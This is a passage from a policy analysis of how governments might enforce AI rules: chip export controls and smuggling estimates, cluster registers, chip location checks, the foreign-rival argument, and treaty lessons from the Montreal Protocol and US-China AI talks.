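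Requiring licences for chip exports to China does little if the chips reach China through other countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the US government sees a higher risk of diversion in those countries. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes going further by having the government certify chip distributors and make them use approved shippers, who would report to BIS.

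### How many chips get through

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, forecast that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried. CNAS (2023) thought the number should ideally be in the tens or hundreds.

The real number was probably much higher. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably grown large enough to significantly undermine the controls. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, later extended the estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI built its own model of both years. The table gives their results in H100-equivalents, which count a faster chip as several H100s, with 90% intervals in brackets.

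| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

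Epoch AI based its total on two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted the sum down for allegations that might be false and up for undetected smuggling. For the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling restricted chips in China and how much each sold.

The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggled chips that investigators know about. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total number of smuggled chips would be four times the known number at 25%, ten times at 10%, and 1.25 times at 80%.

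Two cases also supply almost 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. In one, the US government is prosecuting people linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of technology. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of all the chips did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and the evidence comes from journalists, not a court. If either allegation were badly exaggerated, the estimate from indictments and investigations would fall sharply.

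Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is about nine times the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The chips are spread among many buyers, so they do not amount to nine frontier clusters. But the controls have only made computing power more expensive in China, and have not kept frontier quantities of it out. Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, which nobody would pay if the chips were freely available.

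Prosecutors have begun to win cases. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case that Epoch AI counts as 1,776 H100s. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of Super Micro and a former sales manager, but not the company itself.

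Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, was arrested the same month on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware and has not yet been tried. He could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, which also reports that Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips in September.

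Prison matters because fines alone would have to be very large to deter brokers. One broker on Epoch AI's list handled chips that cost about $180 million at the manufacturer's price and sold for about $230 million, a gain of up to $50 million. If one in four such deals led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, which few brokers could pay.

### Registers of large clusters

A register would record who owns each large cluster and how many chips it contains. An enforcer could subtract the registered chips from the chips sold and investigate the difference.

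The Megaspeed case shows how this works. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. An inspector would need both numbers to know to ask the company where the other roughly 50,000 chips were. The gap does not prove smuggling, because some chips could have been in storage or on their way to a site.

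The United States once planned to collect information of this kind. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed used above. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule restores a small part of this reporting. Exporters that use its exemption for American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries must report monthly who bought the chips, who owns the buyer, where the chips went and how many there were.

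Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use helps verify the chip count, since a data centre that declares 1,000 chips but draws enough electricity for 10,000 may have chips it didn't declare.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

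A company that cannot buy chips can rent them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. Chinese companies could therefore generally train models on Nvidia chips in another country without breaking American law, and the smuggling estimates do not include any of that computing power.

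The November rule closes much of this gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 750 H100s provide that much, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA.

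Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a restricted customer after it receives the chips. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

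At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit applies far below the scale of frontier training. Linked data centres that share a workload count together towards the limit.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals "contestable". If a cloud company challenged the rule in court, it could quote the bureau's earlier advice. Congress could settle the matter by passing the bill, which would give Commerce explicit authority over rentals.

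Nvidia may be able to enforce customer checks faster than any court. Faisal cites a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) for their customer lists before allocating chips to them. Nvidia has not published such a requirement and declined to comment. While demand for chips exceeds supply, a neocloud that refuses to share its list risks having no chips to rent out.

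These checks establish who owns a customer, but not what the customer is training or how carefully. A Chinese company needs a licence and an American one does not, regardless of how well either tests for safety. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was aimed at safety. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

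### Chips that report their location

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. Network delays can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The reply must carry a cryptographic signature that shows which chip sent it.

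The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not always whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore, which are separated by a narrow strait.

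Nvidia already has software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence. The company announced on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool lets an owner prove during a BIS audit which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. It has not given a start date, and it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

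The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the covered GPUs were all H100s, they would be about 0.5% of that total, which has grown since. The software works only if the owner installs it. If a chip stops reporting, it may be broken, switched off or in another country, and someone has to visit the site to find out which.

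The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Companies would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. The version described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) would accept data centre inspections, written statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Written statements would add little, because dishonest buyers can easily sign them too.

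The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March that the bill's tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. But Nvidia has decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on its own customers, which makes the association's objection much harder to maintain.

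### Chips that stop without a licence

Tracking can show that a chip is in the wrong place, but it doesn't disable the chip. Researchers have proposed chips that would stop working in such cases. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines one version, called "offline licensing".

The chip would contain a counter, a unique identity and a public key for checking digital signatures. The licensing authority would use the matching private key to sign a licence that allowed one particular chip to perform a certain number of operations. Once the chip had used up this allowance, it would slow down or stop until the owner loaded a new licence. The chip could check the signature by itself, so it would not need to be online.

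Suppose each licence covered 10^21 operations, about a month of heavy use for an H100. If someone diverted 32,000 such chips the day after renewal, they could complete only about a third of a 10^26-operation run. This limit would hold even if the authority never found the chips or won a case against whoever had them. In the deterrence condition, the limit would reduce g directly, so a low p would matter less.

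No manufacturer is known to sell AI chips with such a system. It would have to withstand tampering by skilled owners who could study the hardware for years, and one leaked private key could defeat it on every chip. It also would not cover the millions of chips already in use. Even if Nvidia put it in every chip from 2028, older chips would remain useful for several years.

The people who hold the private key could also shut down a hospital's computers or an ally's data centres by withholding renewals. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the danger is real. Requiring several governments to approve any refusal to renew would reduce the risk of abuse but slow decisions.

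### How long the control lasts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

If efficiency improves r times a year, the computing power needed for the same result falls by a factor of k after

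t = log k / log r

years. A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore loses its meaning fairly quickly:

| Efficiency gain per year | A 10^26 result needs only 10^25 after | A 32,000-chip run fits on 750 chips after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |

Once the time in the last column has passed, a company could rent enough chips for such a run without crossing the limit in the November rule. Governments can lower their thresholds as efficiency improves, but then they have to watch many more people. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,200 H100s. These would cost $112 million at the price above, which many ordinary businesses could afford.

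Better training methods also help the developers with the most chips, so chip controls can preserve a lead for longer than they can keep any particular capability out of reach. That lead is enough for staying ahead of China. But if the aim is to stop anyone from training a model that can help make a biological weapon, the controls provide a delay of perhaps two or three years, and governments have to use that time to prepare defences.

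### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights can end the control much sooner. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed model in January could therefore be available for download by May. The lag is an average and may be longer for some abilities, but it is far shorter than any of the times in the table.

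A model's weights are a file of numbers. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model without contacting the developer again, and can pass on a perfect copy. Those copies keep working even if a court orders the developer to take the model down. Anyone who has one can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold it. That is one two-thousandth of the cluster in the training example. A licence threshold or register designed for large clusters would not cover sixteen chips.

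Export law no longer controls model weights as such. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule removed a Biden-era control on them. That control had never covered published weights.

An enforcer can still act before a developer publishes a model, while the developer needs a large cluster to train it. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has admitted that chip controls are the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress. Tighter controls could lengthen the four-month lag by slowing such developers, but they could not undo a release. Any rule that requires dangerous-capability tests for an open-weight model therefore has to apply before the developer publishes it.

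### Surveillance, cost and lost sales

Tracking gives a chip supplier information about its customers' business. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence sends technical data from customers' servers to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A European cloud company may reasonably object to sharing such data with a supplier that answers to the American government. Suspicion of tracking can also reduce sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location features.

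A location check requires only the chip's identity and how long it took to respond. A law could limit collection to those two pieces of data and forbid the supplier to use them for anything else. Customer lists are more sensitive, and it would be better for a government agency or an independent auditor to hold them than a company that decides who gets the next batch of chips.

Tracking equipment need not cost much. Even if it added $100 to the price of a $35,000 chip, the increase would be 0.3%. Licences and paperwork are a heavier burden, and they fall partly on firms not suspected of wrongdoing. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers based in Israel, among other places, cannot qualify for one of the rule's main exemptions and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

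Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October, according to Eastland, and has told investors to expect nothing from China. In July it said that restrictions on Southeast Asia could have "a material impact" on its business, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can withhold chips from one customer and sell many of them to another, so it loses much less profit than the revenue it gives up from the first customer. That would change if supply caught up with demand.

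Lost sales could weaken the export controls themselves. Every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia is a potential customer for Huawei, and China maintains that the restrictions have strengthened its own chip industry. The Match Act is meant to slow that industry's progress by keeping advanced chipmaking machines out of China, but it needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Once Chinese factories can supply enough good chips for frontier training, the United States will no longer be able to use export licences to control who in China can attempt it.

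## Reaching developers in other countries

A country can regulate its own AI developers strictly and still suffer the accident it wanted to prevent, because a foreign developer can build the same system. Opponents of regulation argue that strict rules make this more likely by slowing domestic companies and letting foreign ones take the market.

### The foreign-rival argument

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes many proponents of this view. Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should beat China by innovating faster, and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, complained that President Biden's executive order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI told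 the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google said policy decisions would determine who wins.

OpenAI and Google would profit from lighter rules, but people who fear AI also argue that slowing down would help rivals. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said even worried developers are afraid to slow down in case a rival company or country pushes ahead, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

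Someone who takes the danger seriously could argue that a domestic rule makes domestic systems safer but raises the chance that a foreign company takes the lead. On this view, if that company is less careful and the effects of an accident would cross borders, the country may end up in more danger than before, with less capable AI to defend itself.

Some invented numbers show what this requires. Suppose the leading system has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe if an unregulated American company builds it, 1% if a regulated American company does, and 5% if a Chinese company does. Without a rule, a Chinese company has a 20% chance of leading, so the risk is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 5% = 3.4%. With the rule, if a Chinese company has a chance x of leading, the risk is

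(1 − x) × 1% + x × 5%

This stays below 3.4% as long as x is below 60%. The rule would have to triple China's chance of leading before it increased the overall risk. If Chinese developers posed the same 3% risk as unregulated American ones, the rule would reduce the overall risk even if it made a Chinese lead almost certain. The calculation leaves out the military and political power that a lead might bring, which many supporters of the argument care about most.

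### Abiri's reply

Abiri, a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to win the AI race. In his view, the policy makes sense only if three assumptions are all true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and winning adds more security than hasty development takes away.

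He cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies only $9.3 billion. Methods spread through published research, open models and staff who change jobs.

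These figures probably exaggerate how much China caught up. Abiri also cites MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points in a year, but the leading models were already close to the maximum score and had little room to improve. A short lead also supports both sides of the argument. Being first is worth less when a rival soon has the same abilities, but a month's delay is more likely to lose the lead. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, and data from 2024 cannot settle whether it will.

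A rule that slows the leading American developer also slows Chinese developers if they mostly copy American advances, but if they can make the same advances independently, they will overtake it. Abiri cites work arguing that advancing the state of the art is harder than catching up with it, which suggests that followers would not immediately pass a leader that slowed down.

Abiri's evidence that rules place little burden on companies is weaker. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and set deadlines. These cases show that better regulation can reduce delays, but not that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones. He accepts that poor rules are expensive,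 and mentions an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act costs American banks more than $50 billion a year.

In AI, the argument about foreign rivals is weak against the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which cost little to meet, but it is a serious objection to a compulsory test that delays every release by a month.

China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before a company offers a generative model to the public, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months. These rules show that the government is willing to delay Chinese companies, but they are largely about political content, so they don't show that it would do the same to prevent a catastrophe.

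Whether the third assumption holds depends mostly on where the harm occurs. If a chatbot gives patients bad advice, a national rule that covers every product on sale protects that country's patients, whoever leads the race. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims may live anywhere, and a national rule removes only the danger from domestic developers. Abiri argues that racing makes such harms worse because dangerous abilities soon reach everyone. That is a good reason not to race, but it also means that no country can protect itself from these harms with domestic rules alone.

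### Threats to leave and products held back

Companies threaten to leave more often than they leave. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days, and OpenAI opened a Dublin office that year. Anthropic warned in 2025 that American developers might have to move overseas, but the warning, as Abiri quotes it, was about energy supply. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the survey covered only intentions, and the founders' reasons included access to capital and talent.

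Holding back a product is much more common:

| Company | Rule or order | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Italian privacy order | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy | Restored it after four weeks, with changes |
| Google, 2023 | EU privacy law | Released the chatbot Bard widely, but not in the EU | EU release two months later |
| Baidu, 2023 | Chinese security assessment | Held back ERNIE Bot | Public release after about six months |
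| Apple, 2024 | EU competition rules for large platforms | Held back AI features from European iPhones | Released most of them in spring 2025 |
| Meta, 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation, in its words | Withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU | Kept the restriction for Llama 4 in 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | US order restricting foreigners' access | Withdrew two models for everybody | Withdrawal was temporary |

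Most of these rules concerned privacy, competition or national security, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety laws. The delays were also usually short, and a company may blame regulation for delaying a product that was not ready. But judging by the table, AI companies seem more likely to avoid rules by delaying a release in one region than by moving to another country.

Moving is expensive because a company needs its staff, data centres and investors. A law that applies wherever the model is sold would also still cover the company after it moved. A government can also try to stop companies from leaving. President Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

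### Market access

A state can bind a foreign company by making its rules a condition of selling to the state's residents. The AI Act, for example, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, no matter where the provider is based or where it trained the model. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, a fifth of it from Europe, and keeps 40% of its revenue as profit. Its European profit is $3.2 billion a year, so it would rather accept a rule that costs it $1 billion than leave. A second developer with the same profit margin and $10 million a year in European revenue makes $4 million there, and would leave rather than pay much more than that. If it has no property in Europe that the Commission could seize, the largest penalty it faces is losing the European market. In the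 deterrence condition, F is then only $4 million a year, whatever fine the law allows.

A government that controls access to its market can also influence what companies do elsewhere. Companies often follow European rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, called this the "Brussels effect." In AI, it should work best for rules that apply to the model itself. A developer trains a model once, so if Europe requires a safer training method, the rest of the world gets the safer model as well. Release dates, however, are easy to vary by region. If Europe requires two more months of testing, a developer can launch in America first, and Europeans remain exposed to any accident there whose effects reach Europe.

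The tool fails against a developer that does not need the customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos and a scaled-back version called Fable 5, as Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* explains. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off. Within weeks, as Fast Company Middle East recounts, a Chinese developer called Moonshot AI had brought out a model named Kimi K3 and made its full weights public. The US order could not bind Moonshot, and once the weights were public in July, even Moonshot could not have recalled them.

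The AI Act can apply to models that developers give away, and those with systemic risk are not exempt from its heavier duties. But if Moonshot ignored a European order about K3, the Commission could mainly act against others, such as websites that host the model, cloud companies that run it and businesses that build on it. That would keep K3 out of many European products but would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded it. No authority is known to have accused Moonshot of breaking a rule with K3.

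In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

### What makes a treaty hold

Rules that reach every developer need the cooperation of other governments. No court can force a government to keep a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asked when countries would join one and comply out of self-interest. In his model in "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994), a treaty can keep many members only when countries would gain little by cooperating.

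Suppose ten countries face the same danger. If one of them restrains its developers, it loses 5, and all ten countries, itself included, gain 2 each. If all ten do this, each has a net gain of 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. But if one country stops while the others continue, it avoids the loss of 5 and gives up a gain of only 2.

A treaty with three members holds. Each member gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, and if one left, the other two would each lose 1 (2 × 2 − 5 = −1) and would abandon the treaty. A fourth country stays out because it gains 6 from the members' restraint as an outsider and would gain only 3 as a member. So seven of the ten countries never join, although all ten would be better off if they did.

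Barrett's later book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains how a treaty can change these incentives. Suppose the members restrict trade with outsiders, so that an outsider loses 1 for every member. A country still loses a net 3 by joining, but once there are four members, it loses 4 by staying out. The fifth country therefore joins, which gives the sixth a stronger reason to join. When all ten are members, a country that leaves gains 3 but loses 9.

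The treaty needs enough members at the start, four in this example, to get past the tipping point. The threat of trade restrictions also has to be credible. Restrictions hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders will ignore the threat if they expect the members to back down.

### The Montreal Protocol

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The treaty required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in January 1989. This requirement ensured that the treaty started with enough members to make staying out expensive.

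Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. They later also banned imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The threat of trade restrictions was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without the restrictions, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. South Korea, a large exporter, joined in 1992. Members rarely had to use the restrictions because nearly every country joined, including every member of the United Nations by 2009.

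Poorer countries also received help. They could wait ten years longer before cutting their consumption, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and the members promised another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

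The treaty's best-documented violation involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production.

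The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% or more of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government stepped up inspections. Global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly the level before the increase.

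The measurements could identify the region but not the factory, so someone still had to inspect sites in person. About six years also passed between the start of the increase and its publication, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. Part of the global increase remains unexplained because few stations are close enough to other possible sources.

### What AI lacks by comparison

CFC-11 mixes through the atmosphere and stays there for decades, so scientists can detect a secret factory without the host country's permission. An AI training run leaves no such trace. Other countries can look for chips, buildings and power use, but these do not show whether a developer skipped a safety test or what its model can do.

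CFCs were also cheap to give up. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated then that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits if other countries took part, or $1.4 trillion if it acted alone. Companies such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. An AI developer that slows down has no substitute to sell, and a government may believe that its rival would gain a military advantage. A foam company that cheated by using CFC-11 saved a little on materials, while a developer that secretly broke a limit on AI could win the whole market.

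Governments had reasonably firm science about ozone, but nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it becomes uncontrollable. In "Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty" (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of not knowing such a threshold. Groups of ten people had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they knew the amount required, they usually raised it. When they knew only a range, cooperation collapsed, because each player hoped that a smaller sum would do. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference. In negotiations over AI, agreeing on a specific limit may therefore matter more than agreeing on the size of the danger.

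A useful AI agreement could begin with two members instead of dozens, because the United States and China have most of the frontier developers. Members could also refuse to sell chips to non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. But the United States withholds advanced chips from China whatever China does about safety, so the controls currently give China no reason to accept limits. To work like the Montreal restrictions, the chip controls would have to ease when a country joined, and many American politicians would object that this arms a rival.

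### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, while he was rejecting guardrails in public.

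After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

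Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither side would have to act on what it learned.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no federal reporting requirement of this kind, and California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, so the US government might have had nothing to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close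 to the most that US-China relations allow.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action on its own. The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anybody would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

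The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU reports that he didn't say what they would contain, or when or how they would apply. In Shenzhen he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China's commerce ministry was threatening to retaliate for the new American chip restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

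So far, the two countries have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to respect an oral understanding about weapons. None of this limits what a developer may build, and a country that broke the understanding would face no agreed consequence.

### Proposals for an international limit

OpenAI made the most prominent proposal from a company on 30 November. It wants frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Such an agreement could help cautious companies slow down together but, as in Barrett's example, each company would gain by leaving unless governments added a penalty.

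Others want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to ban it and pause advanced AI development, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026). In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence at home and commit the government to seeking an international agreement. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls it the world's first bill of its kind in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. ControlAI has shown a similar draft to members of Congress. On China, he says the United States should combine its own ban with bilateral agreements and work with allies to deter anyone else from building superintelligence.

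A ban needs a definition that an inspector can apply before the system exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, tried to write one in a draft agreement published in November 2025. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and require countries to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

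The draft specifies where the line is, which Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests is the important question. It would also be extremely expensive for the countries that signed it. Developers passed 10^24 operations years ago, so the limit would stop every company now at the frontier from training a successor to its current models, and inspectors would have to watch computing clusters that a small business can afford. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly backed a numerical limit of any size.

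## Making compliance pay

Fines, chip controls and trade restrictions make breaking a rule more expensive. A government can also make compliance cheaper or reward companies that comply, so that a smaller penalty is enough to deter violations.

Suppose a developer that complies receives a reward worth R, and a developer that breaks the rule has a chance q of collecting it anyway. Breaking the rule does not pay if

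p × F + (1 − q) × R > g

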